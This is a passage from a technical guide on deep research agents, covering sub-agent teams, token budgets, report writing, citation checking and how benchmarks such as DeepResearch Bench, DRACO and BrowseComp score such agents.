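An agent can also write notes to a file and read them back later. Unlike a summary, a file keeps the exact wording, and the harness can store whole pages there too. Hsu and colleagues also kept their ranking of 1,000 documents outside the context window. Notes require extra calls, and they only help if the agent opens them again. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), the lead agent in its research product saves its plan to memory at the start, because the harness cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens. Anthropic also built the system to resume from saved state after an error, since restarting a long run is expensive and annoys users.

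Having a cheaper model pass on only the relevant passage of a page saves money by keeping the rest out of the main model's context, though it risks losing details such as the U-55 commanders' dates. Claude Haiku 4.5, which costs $1 per million input tokens, can read a 25,000-token documentation page and copy out a 500-token passage for about 3 cents. Putting the whole page into the context of Opus 5.5 and carrying it through 40 more steps costs about 32 cents.

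Code can do the same job. In what Anthropic calls programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short program that calls the search or fetch tool, filters the results and prints only the lines it needs. The program copies text exactly, so it can't distort a quotation, but it finds only what the model wrote it to look for.

### A lead agent with sub-agents

Dividing the work among several agents can also reduce the number of tokens read. By the formula for the cost of a run, five agents taking ten steps each would read 220,000 tokens apiece, or 1.1 million in total, compared with 5.1 million for one agent that takes all fifty steps. In practice, a team usually takes more steps in total than a single agent would. Anthropic found in 2025 that single agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and systems with several agents used about fifteen times as many as a chat.

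In Anthropic's design, the lead agent plans the investigation and starts several sub-agents, typically three to five. Each has its own context window and a task description with an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and boundaries that separate its task from the others. The sub-agents search, read and return condensed findings, which keeps the lead agent's context short because the pages themselves never enter it. The lead agent combines the findings, decides whether to start more sub-agents, and then passes everything to a separate agent that adds the citations.

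Poor task descriptions waste much of this effort. When the lead agent gave instructions as brief as "research the semiconductor shortage", one sub-agent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others both investigated current supply chains. Early versions also started 50 sub-agents for simple questions. Anthropic responded by specifying in the prompt how much effort to use: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten sub-agents for complex research.

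A sub-agent may leave a finding out of its reply because it doesn't know why the finding matters, and the lead agent may leave a condition out of the task. In one of Anthropic's later designs, a sub-agent sees only the lead's instructions, not the user's question. If the lead agent in the Carpathia example asks for the birthplace of "the U-boat commander Werner", a sub-agent can return Freiburg with a genuine source, but it can't know that the man must have commanded a submarine in 1918.

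A stricter format for the replies helps with some of these problems. *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents PTAH, a system in which a planner divides a report into sections and one researcher works on each. Each researcher returns findings, the evidence for each claim, figures, references and instructions for the writer. A verifier checks this package and sends it back if the sources don't support the claims.

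On DeepResearch Bench, a test of report writing, PTAH scored 45.2 and WebThinker, a single agent, scored 45.0. On DeepConsult, PTAH scored 16.2 and WebThinker scored 7.4. PTAH also adds pictures and revises its drafts several times, so we can't tell from these scores what effect splitting the work had.

### One agent against several on the same model

In Anthropic's first published comparison, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents led by the larger Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 by 90.2% on an internal research test. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among its sub-agents, while the single agent searched one company at a time and failed.

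The later comparisons on BrowseComp show smaller differences. In the table, the score for Opus 4.6 is corrected for leaked answers, and the last column gives the net reduction in questions the model got wrong.

| Model | One agent, up to 10 million tokens | Several agents | Gain in points | Fewer wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6%: a lead agent with up to 1 million tokens, plus sub-agents with 200,000-token windows | 2.8 | 17% |
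| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5%: a lead agent with no limit, plus sub-agents with 200,000-token windows | 4.2 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 85.4%: five equal agents with up to 1 million tokens each | 1.1 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.5% | 93.6%: ten equal agents with up to 1 million tokens each | 3.1 | 33% |

The Opus 5 figures, which Anthropic published in July 2026, come from a pre-release configuration. R&D World (2026) lists a somewhat larger gain for Claude Mythos 5, from 88.0% to 93.3%. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so a score in this range varies by about a point between runs by chance. The five-agent team's 1.1-point gain could be noise, but the larger gains are probably real. The rows can't be reliably compared with each other because Anthropic changed the harness between models.

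The gap between 90.2% and these few points has several possible causes. The 90.2% is a relative improvement on a different test, which probably contained many questions that split easily into parts, like the one about board members. Single agents have also improved, and Opus 4.6 and its successors can work through 10 million tokens by compacting, so they no longer need sub-agents just to get past the context window limit.

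Extra agents raised Opus 4.6's score on DeepSearchQA only from 91.3% to 92.5%, even though the benchmark's 900 questions ask for complete lists and so should suit parallel work. Each agent could compact its context and use up to 3 million tokens.

Speed is now the stronger reason to use a team. The five Opus 4.8 agents took a fifth as long as the single agent but used more tokens. They were no faster on questions that earlier Claude models had always answered correctly, probably because coordination took up the time they saved. On questions that earlier models got wrong more than half the time, the median speed-up was about threefold. With Opus 5, five agents were 5.6 times as fast as one and ten agents were 5.9 times as fast, so the second five added very little speed.

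Dividing a job among five agents can make it at most five times as fast. Part of the 5.6-fold speedup must therefore come from the team doing less work in sequence, perhaps because the limit of 1 million tokens per agent ends hopeless searches earlier than the single agent's limit of 10 million. Anthropic calculates these times from token counts, standard processing speeds and measured tool time, so users may see different times.

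Extra agents help most with questions whose searches can run in parallel, like the table of twenty countries, and least when each search depends on the one before, as in the Carpathia question. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that they also help less with tasks in which all agents need the same context, and that the value of the answer has to justify the extra tokens.

Recent models can manage much larger teams. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 coordinated hundreds of sub-agents on engineering work, and in some cases more than a thousand. This doesn't show that such teams are useful for research. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives multi-agent results only for coding.

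### How far more tokens help

In Anthropic's 2025 analysis of BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. Anthropic took the result as support for using several agents, because together they can use more tokens. But the result is a correlation, and a single agent with a larger token budget would also use more tokens.

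How much a larger budget helps depends on the model. Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, improved on very hard questions as Anthropic raised the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens, while the older Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from a higher limit. At the same average number of tokens, Opus 4.6 scored 20 points higher than Opus 4.5. In 2025, doubling Claude Sonnet 3.7's budget improved results less than switching to Sonnet 4 did. Developers who can spend more should probably try a better model before a larger budget.

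Accuracy rises quickly at first and then more slowly as the budget grows. In OpenRouter's test, Opus 5 with Perplexity's search gained nearly 8 points on average for each extra turn between 1 and 5, and about 1 point for each between 5 and 25. On the fixed library that Hsu and colleagues used, GPT-5.4 had essentially stopped improving after five minutes. Anthropic's single-agent tests end at 10 million tokens, so they don't show where accuracy levels off for the hardest questions on the live web.

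Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 answered most BrowseComp questions without using its full token allowance, so a high limit adds little to the average cost but can make a single question very expensive. If the limit counts each token once and ignores re-reading, 10 million tokens would fill a 200,000-token context about fifty times. Filling the context once costs roughly $2 on Opus 5.5 with caching, so a question that used the whole limit would cost about $100.

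## Writing the report and judging it

When a research agent stops searching, it usually has far more text than it can fit in its report. In Perplexity's *DRACO* (2026) tests, the company's agent processed about 780,000 tokens of input per task and produced about 8,800 tokens of output, or some 6,600 words. Most of the work of turning that input into a report is choosing what to keep and recording where it came from.

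### From pages to notes to an outline

The market study in OpenAI's launch announcement requires three figures for each of twenty countries and advice on where to launch a translation app. One page may cover twelve of the countries, while the figures for a single country may come from five pages, so it helps if the agent first turns pages into notes. Each note holds one claim, the exact number or wording, the web address, the date and what the source measured.

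The agent then groups the notes by the question they answer. If it groups them by source, the report tends to summarise one page after another, and gaps are hard to see. If the notes on mobile penetration cover only fourteen countries, for example, the agent can search for the missing ones next.

The outline is a list of headings with notes under each, and it should change as the agent gathers evidence. If the agent finds comparable figures on language learning for only six countries, it can drop that column, or keep it with a warning and base the advice on the other two measures. An agent that sticks to its first outline still has twenty cells to fill, which may be why OpenAI's table includes the share of Americans who regret losing a foreign language.

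### One pass or section by section

The simplest method is to write the whole report in a single reply, with all the notes in the context. This makes the model less likely to repeat itself or give two figures for the same thing, but some sections may come out thin because they all share one reply. In outline-led writing, the harness makes a separate call for each section and supplies only that section's notes. Each section can go into more depth, but the call that writes section five doesn't include the figures from section two unless the harness adds them. The draft then needs a final edit to remove repetitions and contradictions.

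Storm, a 2024 Stanford prototype that wrote Wikipedia-style articles, popularised the outline-led approach. Before drafting, it looked at articles on related subjects to collect different perspectives on the topic. It then simulated conversations in which a writer with each perspective questioned an expert, whose answers came from web searches. Storm built its outline from these conversations and wrote the article section by section. Experienced Wikipedia editors compared its articles with those of a simpler system. The share they judged well organised was 25 percentage points higher for Storm, and the share they judged broad in coverage was 10 points higher. The simpler system also wrote from an outline, so the gain came from the research behind Storm's outline, and the comparison gives little evidence about how either system would compare with writing in one pass.

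Later systems can change the plan as they work. WebThinker (2025) mixes searching and drafting in one run. The system in *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (2026) revises its research plan as findings come in. PTAH, which uses a separate researcher for each section, did only marginally better than WebThinker on DeepResearch Bench, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer either way of writing. For a report of 6,600 words, one pass is probably fine if the notes fit comfortably in the context. Much longer reports are easier to write in sections.

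### When sources disagree

Suppose one source gives a country's mobile penetration as 118% and another gives 82%. Both can be right, because the first may count subscriptions per 100 people and the second the share of people who own a phone. Their average, 100%, would measure neither. The agent should check whether the sources measure the same quantity, in the same year and for the same population, and whether one of them copied the other. If they still disagree, the report should give both figures and explain which one the advice relies on.

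*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes how misleading documents lead research agents to false conclusions. It includes a prompt for an agent that vets a document. The agent identifies the document's central quantitative claim, searches for evidence for and against it, and checks whether the institution the document cites publishes such work. The agent labels the document "real" if at least one credible source supports the claim and "mis" if it finds no corroboration.

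This rule would wrongly reject a new finding or a specialised statistic that only one organisation publishes. It would also accept a false claim that a credible newspaper had repeated. It works better as a warning that a claim needs checking than as a filter that deletes documents.

### Attaching a source to each claim

The writer can cite sources as it drafts, or a separate agent can add citations afterwards, as in Anthropic's research system. Adding them afterwards means the writer only has to produce the prose, but the citing agent then looks for a page that resembles each sentence. If a sentence came from the writer's memory, the agent may still find a page on the same subject, and the reader can't tell that the writer never used that page.

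Citation numbers also go wrong when several agents contribute. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) studies a system in which the writer receives a plan, one-page notes from several researchers and a numbered list of all the addresses that the sub-agents verified. Each researcher numbers its own sources, so "[3]" in one note and "[3]" in another refer to different pages. A harness can avoid the problem by giving every source a permanent label when an agent first opens it and converting the labels to numbers at the end.

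*ScientistOne* (2026), a system for automated research, has the writer tag each claim with its evidence or mark it "unsourced". A verifier then applies a different test to each type of claim:

- It compares a number with the line of the experimental log that the writer cited, allowing for small differences, for a position up to three lines off, and for units such as percentages and fractions.
- For a claim about another paper, a language model checks whether that paper's abstract supports it.
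- For a claim about method, it looks for substantial overlap between the wording and the log.

The verifier deletes claims with no source or a malformed tag. Checking a citation against only the paper's abstract takes little compute, but it can reject good citations because the abstract often leaves out the detail that the citing sentence relies on.

For a web report, the equivalent check is to reopen each cited page and look for the passage that supports the claim. Checking 32 citations to pages of 2,500 tokens means reading 80,000 tokens, which costs about 8 cents on Claude Haiku 4.5. If the agent finds no supporting passage, it can correct the claim, remove it, or find a better source.

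### Why there is no answer key

Two competent analysts could recommend different countries for the translation app, leave out different details, and both write good reports. This makes a report harder to judge than a fact anyone can look up, such as the iPhone's market share in Brazil. In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts independently grade the same reports. When two reports answered the same task, the experts agreed on which was better only 68.4% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

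One response is to grade only the parts of a report that someone can check. *Characterizing Deep Research* (2025) treats the answer to a research task as a list of claims and ignores style. Its 100 test queries include requests to find every paper that uses all of several named datasets, and to find out whether earlier papers have already explored a research idea. This grading is more objective, but it works best for questions with something close to one right answer. It can't assess whether the advice in a market study follows from the evidence.

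### DeepResearch Bench and its quality score

DeepResearch Bench has 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. Du and colleagues filtered 96,147 queries from a chatbot's logs down to 44,019 that called for research, then divided the tasks among 22 fields in proportion to each field's share of those queries. PhDs and practitioners with more than five years' experience proposed the tasks, but the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the grading criteria.

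The quality score is called RACE. For each task, the judge sets weights for four dimensions: comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. It then writes specific criteria for each dimension, with weights of their own. Next it reads the report alongside a reference report on the same task and marks both on every criterion. The weighted marks give each report a total $T$, and the final score is

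$$S = 100 \times \frac{T_{\text{report}}}{T_{\text{report}} + T_{\text{reference}}}$$

A report that earns as many points as the reference therefore scores 50. OpenAI's agent scored 46.98 in 2025, so it earned about 89% of the reference's points. The formula compresses differences, so a report that earns 9 points when the reference earns 8 scores only 53.

The reference reports came from Google's own Deep Research in April 2025, so Gemini's top score of 48.88 is close to what a product should get when compared with itself. The judge is also a Google model. Du and colleagues advise relying more on rankings and proportional differences than on absolute scores.

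Newer models score little or no higher than the reference. Wizwand's *Report Synthesis on DeepResearch Bench (DRB)*, a leaderboard with scores from May 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 50.6, Gemini 3 Pro at 49.6 and OpenAI's agent at 47. Models improved a great deal in that time, so the scale probably no longer measures improvement well.

### Counting citations

RACE removes citations from a report before grading it, because long or complex ones can disturb the judge. A report with invented sources could therefore score as well as one with real ones. DeepResearch Bench checks citations in a separate test called FACT. A language model extracts each statement with the URL it cites and merges duplicates. The system then downloads the text of each page, and a model decides whether it supports the statement. FACT measures the share of citations that are supported and the average number of supported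 citations per report.

| System (2025) | RACE score | Citations that hold | Supported citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.9 | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 40.7 | 93.7% | 32.5 |

The two systems with the best reports had the least reliable citations. Gemini's reports contained more than three times as many supported citations as Perplexity's, but also about 25 unsupported ones, compared with about 3 for Perplexity.

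Neither FACT figure covers claims that have no citation at all. Suppose a report makes 40 claims, cites a source for 32 of them, and the source supports the claim in 24 cases. Then 24 of 32 citations hold, or 75%, but only 24 of 40 claims are both cited and supported, or 60%. The two percentages can come much further apart:

| Report | Claims | Cited | Supported | Citations that hold | Claims both cited and supported |
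|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report above | 40 | 32 | 24 | 75% | 60% |
| A report with few citations | 40 | 10 | 9 | 90% | 22.5% |
| The first report without its 8 unsupported claims | 32 | 24 | 24 | 100% | 75% |
| The first report without its uncited claims either | 24 | 24 | 24 | 100% | 100% |

A vendor that advertises 90% citation accuracy could be selling a system that writes reports like the one in the second row. The last report scores 100% on both percentages, but it leaves out 16 claims, some of which the reader may have needed. A comparison of systems should include both percentages and the number of supported claims.

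### How often the cited page fails to back the sentence

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that readers of AI-written investment research could not verify 10–20% of its claims from the cited sources. One report said a British competition investigation into Amazon ended in February 2024, but the government page it cited gives 3 November. Another gave the correct price, $35 billion, for the chip-design company Synopsys's purchase of Ansys, but cited a web address that had never existed.

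These two errors need different checks. The Amazon citation leads to a real page on the right subject, so only someone who reads the page will notice the wrong date. The Synopsys claim is true but its link doesn't work, which a program that tests links would catch.

Errors like the one about Amazon are now the main problem. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models on whether the links in their reports worked, whether the linked pages were relevant and whether the facts matched. The models consistently linked to working, relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest measure for every provider. A harness that checks only for dead links will therefore miss most errors.

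The same study found that accuracy fell as the models searched more, while the other two measures stayed stable. More turns clearly help on short questions, but in a report, more searching also adds pages and similar figures to the context, and the model may mix them up. Harder tasks may also need more searches, which would explain part of the decline. The study recommends reading sources more thoroughly rather than collecting more of them.

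In FACT's 2025 results, 10% to 22% of the research agents' citations failed, which is close to the finance figure. The tests differ too much to show a trend, but readers should still expect about one bad citation in every five to ten.

### Rubrics that experts write

A rubric is a list of specific criteria, often with weights, and a language model can apply it to a report one criterion at a time. Developers also use rubrics as rewards in training. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a rubric for each of 101 prompts on subjects from history to consumer advice. One expert wrote the prompt and criteria, a second revised them with the first, and a third reviewed the result. The experts had strong technical backgrounds and worked on subjects familiar to them. Language models wrote none of the criteria.

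The 2,593 criteria have weights from −5 to 5. The judge gives each criterion a 1 if the report satisfies it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 otherwise. The score is the weighted sum divided by the sum of the positive weights. Gemini's agent scored 67.7% in late 2025, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. Between 45% and 50% of the failures were in meeting unstated requirements, such as mentioning side effects when explaining a treatment, or in synthesizing several sources.

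DRACO is built from requests that people made to Perplexity. The company sampled 1,000 English requests from September and October 2025 that had drawn a thumbs-down or other negative reaction, which it took as a sign of difficulty. A language model removed personal details and made the requests more specific, and Perplexity kept 100. Twenty-six professionals, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, wrote the grading criteria with help from a language model. About 45% of the tasks went back to their authors because Perplexity's agent scored above 90% on them.

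The result is 3,934 criteria, about 39 per task, and half of them concern factual accuracy. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the normalised score is

$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{\sum_{\text{met}} w_i}{\sum_i \max(0, w_i)}\right)\right) \times 100\%$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$. Harmful errors have negative weights, down to −500 for dangerous medical recommendations, which is probably enough to bring the score for a whole task to zero.

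Suppose the rubric for the translation-app study gives 10 points for phone adoption in all twenty countries, 8 for flagging figures that measure something else, 6 for a reasoned recommendation and 4 for citing primary sources. It deducts 10 if the report presents a substitute figure as the one the user wanted. OpenAI's report might meet every positive criterion except the flagging one and also incur the deduction, scoring 10 points out of 28, or 36%. DRACO also reports an unweighted pass rate, which counts the positive criteria a report meets and the negative ones it avoids. Here that would be 3 out of 5, or 60%.

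Perplexity's agent came first in the February 2026 results with 70.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 with search and code tools scored 59.8%, Gemini's agent 59.0% and OpenAI's older o3 agent 52.1%. Perplexity wrote the benchmark, and the tasks reflect what its users want. But the company picked requests that had disappointed those users and sent back the tasks that were easiest for its agent, so the design doesn't clearly favour that agent.

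The scores have a margin of error of about 0.3 points, but this covers only repeated grading of the same reports, not how much an agent's reports vary from one run to the next.

OpenAI's agent has scored 47.0 on RACE, 66.4% on ResearchRubrics and 52.1% on DRACO, but these scores don't show whether it got better or worse. *DRBench Pro* (2026) warns that comparisons across benchmarks have to account for differences in setup, model version and metric definition.

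### The judge can matter more than the agent

Even scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026), a leaderboard last updated on 23 June 2026, includes these results:

| System | Score | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 86.4% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.4% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 73.2% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Perplexity Deep Research (Opus 4.6) | 70.5% | Gemini 3 Pro |
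| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |

When OpenRouter tested both models with the Gemini 3.1 judge, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 58.8%, below Fable 5, although it appears to lead by 15 points elsewhere. Fable 5's score covers 93 tasks because content filters blocked the other seven. The 21.6-point drop for Opus 4.8 may also reflect a different harness, but Steel.dev considers the judge the main factor.

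Perplexity tried three judges on the same reports:

| System | GPT-5.2 as judge | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's agent (Opus 4.6) | 50.4 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.7 | 59.8 | 70.1 |
| Gemini's agent | 37.8 | 59.0 | 61.4 |
| OpenAI's agent (o3) | 31.7 | 52.1 | 49.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.9 | 46.7 | 58.7 |

DRACO describes the ranking as stable, and that is true of the top four. But OpenAI's agent beats Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.4 points when Gemini 3 Pro is the judge and loses to it by 9.3 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 is. Switching from the Gemini judge to the Claude judge raised the two plain Claude models by 10 and 12 points but Google's agent by only 2.4, and it lowered OpenAI's agent. Perhaps models give higher scores to the kind of report that their own family writes. Three judges are too few to establish this, but the possibility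 is a good reason to choose a judge from a company whose products are not in the test.

### Agreement with experts

Du and colleagues compared RACE with human experts on 50 Chinese tasks and four agents. RACE agreed with the experts' preferences between two reports 71.3% of the time, slightly more than the experts agreed with each other. A simple prompt to score the report agreed with them 58.9% of the time. The agents' average RACE scores also correlated almost perfectly with their average human scores, but there were only four agents, and the simple prompt achieved nearly the same correlation.

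We can interpret the 71.3% with a simple model. Assume that one report in each pair is better and that each expert recognises it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 68.4% when $p$ is about 80%. At that value, a perfect judge would agree with a single expert only about 80% of the time, and RACE would pick the better report about 85% of the time. The 85% estimate is probably too high, because experts can share preferences that have little to do with quality.

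Sharma and colleagues tested how well the judge agreed with humans on single criteria, using nine annotators and 303 reports. They measured agreement with macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict. For a given verdict, F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that matched the humans' and $R$ is the share of the humans' verdicts of that kind that the judge matched. Macro F1 was 0.72–0.76 when the judge could only answer yes or no, and 0.53–0.57 when it could also award partial credit. Part of that difference arises because it is easier to agree on two options than on three.

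Agreement was much higher in *Dr. Bench* (2025), where people rechecked about 35% of a judge's scores and agreed with 99.3% of them. If the checkers could see the judge's scores, they may have accepted any that seemed reasonable, which would make the figure hard to compare with agreement between independent gradings.

### Length and polish

Judges may reward long reports because they are long. Sharma and colleagues found correlations of 0.24–0.28 between length and score for Gemini's and OpenAI's agents, so length accounts for only about 6–8% of the variation. A longer report can also meet more criteria because it contains more. Separating the two effects would take an experiment that varies length and keeps the content the same.

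Length alone doesn't guarantee a good score. On DRACO, OpenAI's o3 agent produced nearly three times as many output tokens as Perplexity's agent and scored 18 points lower.

Polished writing can mislead human readers too. Gemini's agent scored 87.1% on DRACO's presentation criteria but 54.9% on factual accuracy and 51.5% on citations. The other agents' highest scores were also for presentation. A grader who judges such a report by general impression will probably overrate it, so a rubric that scores facts separately is useful.

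### Better ways to use a judge

Judges that mark one report at a time tend to give uniformly high scores. *DR³-Eval* (2026) prompts the judge to use the whole range from 1 to 10 and to reserve 8 and 9 for excellent reports. This instruction is easy to add, but it can make the judge exaggerate small differences.

Comparing two reports directly avoids the problem. Deep Research Arena's *Leaderboard* uses 1,303 such matches to give 15 models Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which the expected chance that A beats B is

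$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Claude Opus 4.6 leads with a rating of 1,205, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has 1,192. A 13-point lead means an expected win rate of 52%, so the two are practically tied. The ratings also depend on the strength of the opponents. Grok 4 won 52% of its matches and Gemini 2.5 Pro 48%, yet Grok's rating is 62 points lower, presumably because it faced weaker opponents. A rating doesn't show whether the better of two reports is good enough to use. The order in which the judge reads the reports also matters, and swapping them lowered RACE's agreement with experts from 71.3% to 69.6%.

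*CompareDR* (2026) grades 360 reports from nine systems individually and also compares them in pairs. Its judgments matched 69 of 80 human preferences (86%), but with so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be between 77% and 92%.

Narrower criteria also help, if people write them. When Sharma and colleagues added short examples to their criteria, agreement with humans rose by 1 to 4 points. When a language model rewrote the criteria in more detail, agreement fell by 15 to 22 points, probably because the new wording changed what the criteria meant. Newer benchmarks use very narrow criteria. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), DeepResearch Bench II derives 9,430 yes-or-no criteria from expert-written articles, and DEER combines a 101-item list with a check of the report's claims.

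A rubric can only catch the errors its author expected. To find others, the judge needs search tools so that it can look up a claim instead of relying on memory. Such a fact-checking agent costs more than a single grading call, which averaged 13 cents per task for RACE, and it can make the same mistakes as the writer. If both use the same search engine, the checker may find the same misleading page and count it as confirmation.

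## Testing an agent with short-answer questions

Grading a report takes expert rubrics and a judge, and changing the judge can move the score by 20 points. A question whose answer is a single name needs only an answer key, but it is hard to write questions that an agent with a search engine can't answer quickly.

### Building a question backwards

Test makers start from the answer to write questions that are hard to answer but easy to check. For example, someone reading a biography of Wilhelm Werner, who was born in Apolda, can write: "A naval officer commanded a submarine for just over two years. The boat had three commanders in all, and 23 days before he left, it sank a ship known for rescuing the survivors of another. Where was he born?" Two articles are enough to confirm every condition, but a reader who starts from the question has no name to search for. A strong model would probably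 guess that the ship is the Carpathia at once, so the author has to test the question on models and search engines before using it.

The conditions also have to rule out everyone else. Suppose 10,000 people fit the opening description, and each further condition holds for one in a hundred. With two conditions, about one other person should also fit. With three, the expected number is 10,000 × 0.01³ = 0.01, so the answer is almost certainly unique. Checking one candidate against three conditions takes three lookups, while checking all 10,000 could take 30,000. The uniqueness estimate assumes that the conditions are independent, which real ones often aren't, and the author can't check the other 9,999 people to confirm it.

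BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, contains 1,266 questions of this kind. To build it, Wei and colleagues (2025) had question writers pick a fact and combine conditions that pointed to it. The writers confirmed that the models of the time failed to answer the question and that five simple Google searches didn't bring up the answer on the first page of results. They also aimed for questions that another person couldn't solve within ten minutes.

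Other people from the same group then tried 1,255 of the questions without AI assistants. They gave up on 888 (71%) after two hours. They answered the other 367, and 317 of those answers matched the key, so they got about 25% right overall. The abandoned attempts alone took at least 1,776 hours, about a year's work for one person.

In the other 50 cases, either the tester made a mistake or the question had a second good answer. *Bathys* (2026), which presents a search agent, documents variants of some reference answers and one BrowseComp question that may be ambiguous. Although it is easy to check that an answer fits the conditions, it is very hard to check that no other answer does.

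An LLM judge grades the agent's final answer by comparing it with the answer key, allowing for differences in wording. This is much simpler than grading a report. However, the questions are puzzles, and few users ask anything like them.

### From 51.5% to above 90%

OpenAI's first deep research agent answered about half of the questions correctly, while GPT-4o with browsing answered 1.9% correctly. The 2025 scores for OpenAI's two agents in this table come from Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, and the last row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The rest come from Steel, which collects published scores with notes on how the developers got them.

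| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI deep research | 51.5% |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 68.9% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 77.9% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 90.1% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 91.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |

Scores rose less smoothly than the table suggests. GPT-5 came out after ChatGPT agent and scored only 54.9%, and The Decoder reported 59.5% for GPT-5 Pro in December 2025. ChatGPT agent combined a model with several browsing tools, so its lead probably came partly from the tools.

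Open-weight models, including Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, now score close to the top as well. AREX-2, a much smaller open model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence with 27 billion parameters, scored 84.0% in September 2026. Tongyi DeepResearch, which is about the same size, had scored 43.4% in late 2025. Part of the gain may come from letting AREX-2 take up to 1,500 turns on a question.

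Teams of agents have gone slightly higher, up to 93.6%.

### What changes a score

A BrowseComp score measures a model together with its search engine, budget and harness. According to Steel's notes on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, the model scored 78.6% when the harness discarded the whole history each time the context filled up, and 69.0% when it used a simple method to condense the history instead. The harness made much less difference to Kimi K3, which scored 91.2% with compaction at 300,000 tokens and 90.4% with a million-token window and no compaction.

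Scores also depend on the turn or token limit and on what happens when the agent reaches it. An agent that runs out of turns before answering gets no credit, so the harness in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) prompts the model to answer shortly before its turns run out, which turns some blank answers into guesses. The report lists Beam at 76.8% and another model, Inkling, at 77.1%. Inkling's score is identical to the one its developer published, so it probably comes from the developer's own test rather than a run in Beam's harness. A 0.3-point difference between scores from two harnesses doesn't show which model is better.

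Leaderboards often mix single agents with teams. Steel ranks GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra first with 92.2%, a score achieved by four agents running in parallel. It ranks Claude Opus 5 fourth with a single-agent score of 90.8%, although a team of ten Opus 5 agents scored higher than Sol Ultra.

Developers can also choose their settings after seeing the results. OpenAI states that its scores are the maximum at any effort, meaning the best result across settings for how long the model reasons. Anthropic reported Opus 4.6's BrowseComp results with thinking turned off because the model did better that way. Both companies disclose this, but picking the best of several noisy results inflates the score. If a system answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard deviation between repeated runs is at most

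$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is 0.8 points for $p = 0.915$ and $n = 1{,}266$. If four settings are equally good and each result varies by that much, the best of the four will be about 0.8 points too high on average. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5 is 0.7 points, or about nine questions.

Published figures for the same model differ by similar amounts. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as a single agent in different configurations, with scores that include 90.8%, 90.5% and 90.2%. Steel gives Claude Mythos Preview 86.9%, while R&D World gives it 87.9%. Differences of one or two points near the top are therefore weak evidence that one system is better.

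### One run or several

Some scores come from several attempts at each question. What matters is how the system picks its final answer. If the grader counts a question as solved when any of $k$ attempts matches the key, the score is called pass@k. Independent attempts with a success rate of $p$ would give

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

and real attempts are far from independent. Opus 4.6 succeeded 68.0% of the time on WebArena, a test of operating websites, and solved 74.0% of the tasks at least once in five attempts. The formula predicts 99.7%. Most of the failures were on the same tasks every time, so retrying couldn't fix them.

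Pass@k doesn't describe what a user gets, because a user has no answer key and can't tell which of the five attempts succeeded. A fairer method is to have the system pick one of its answers without the key. OpenAI's launch announcement for deep research reported 67.4% on GAIA for a single run and 72.6% for the most common answer among 64 runs, a gain of about five points for 64 times as much computation.

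Another method is to check each answer and retry if the check fails. *Bathys* reports the answer from the first run that passes the system's own verification. Suppose a run is right with probability $p$, and the verifier accepts right answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. If the system retries until the verifier accepts an answer, that answer is right with probability

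$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

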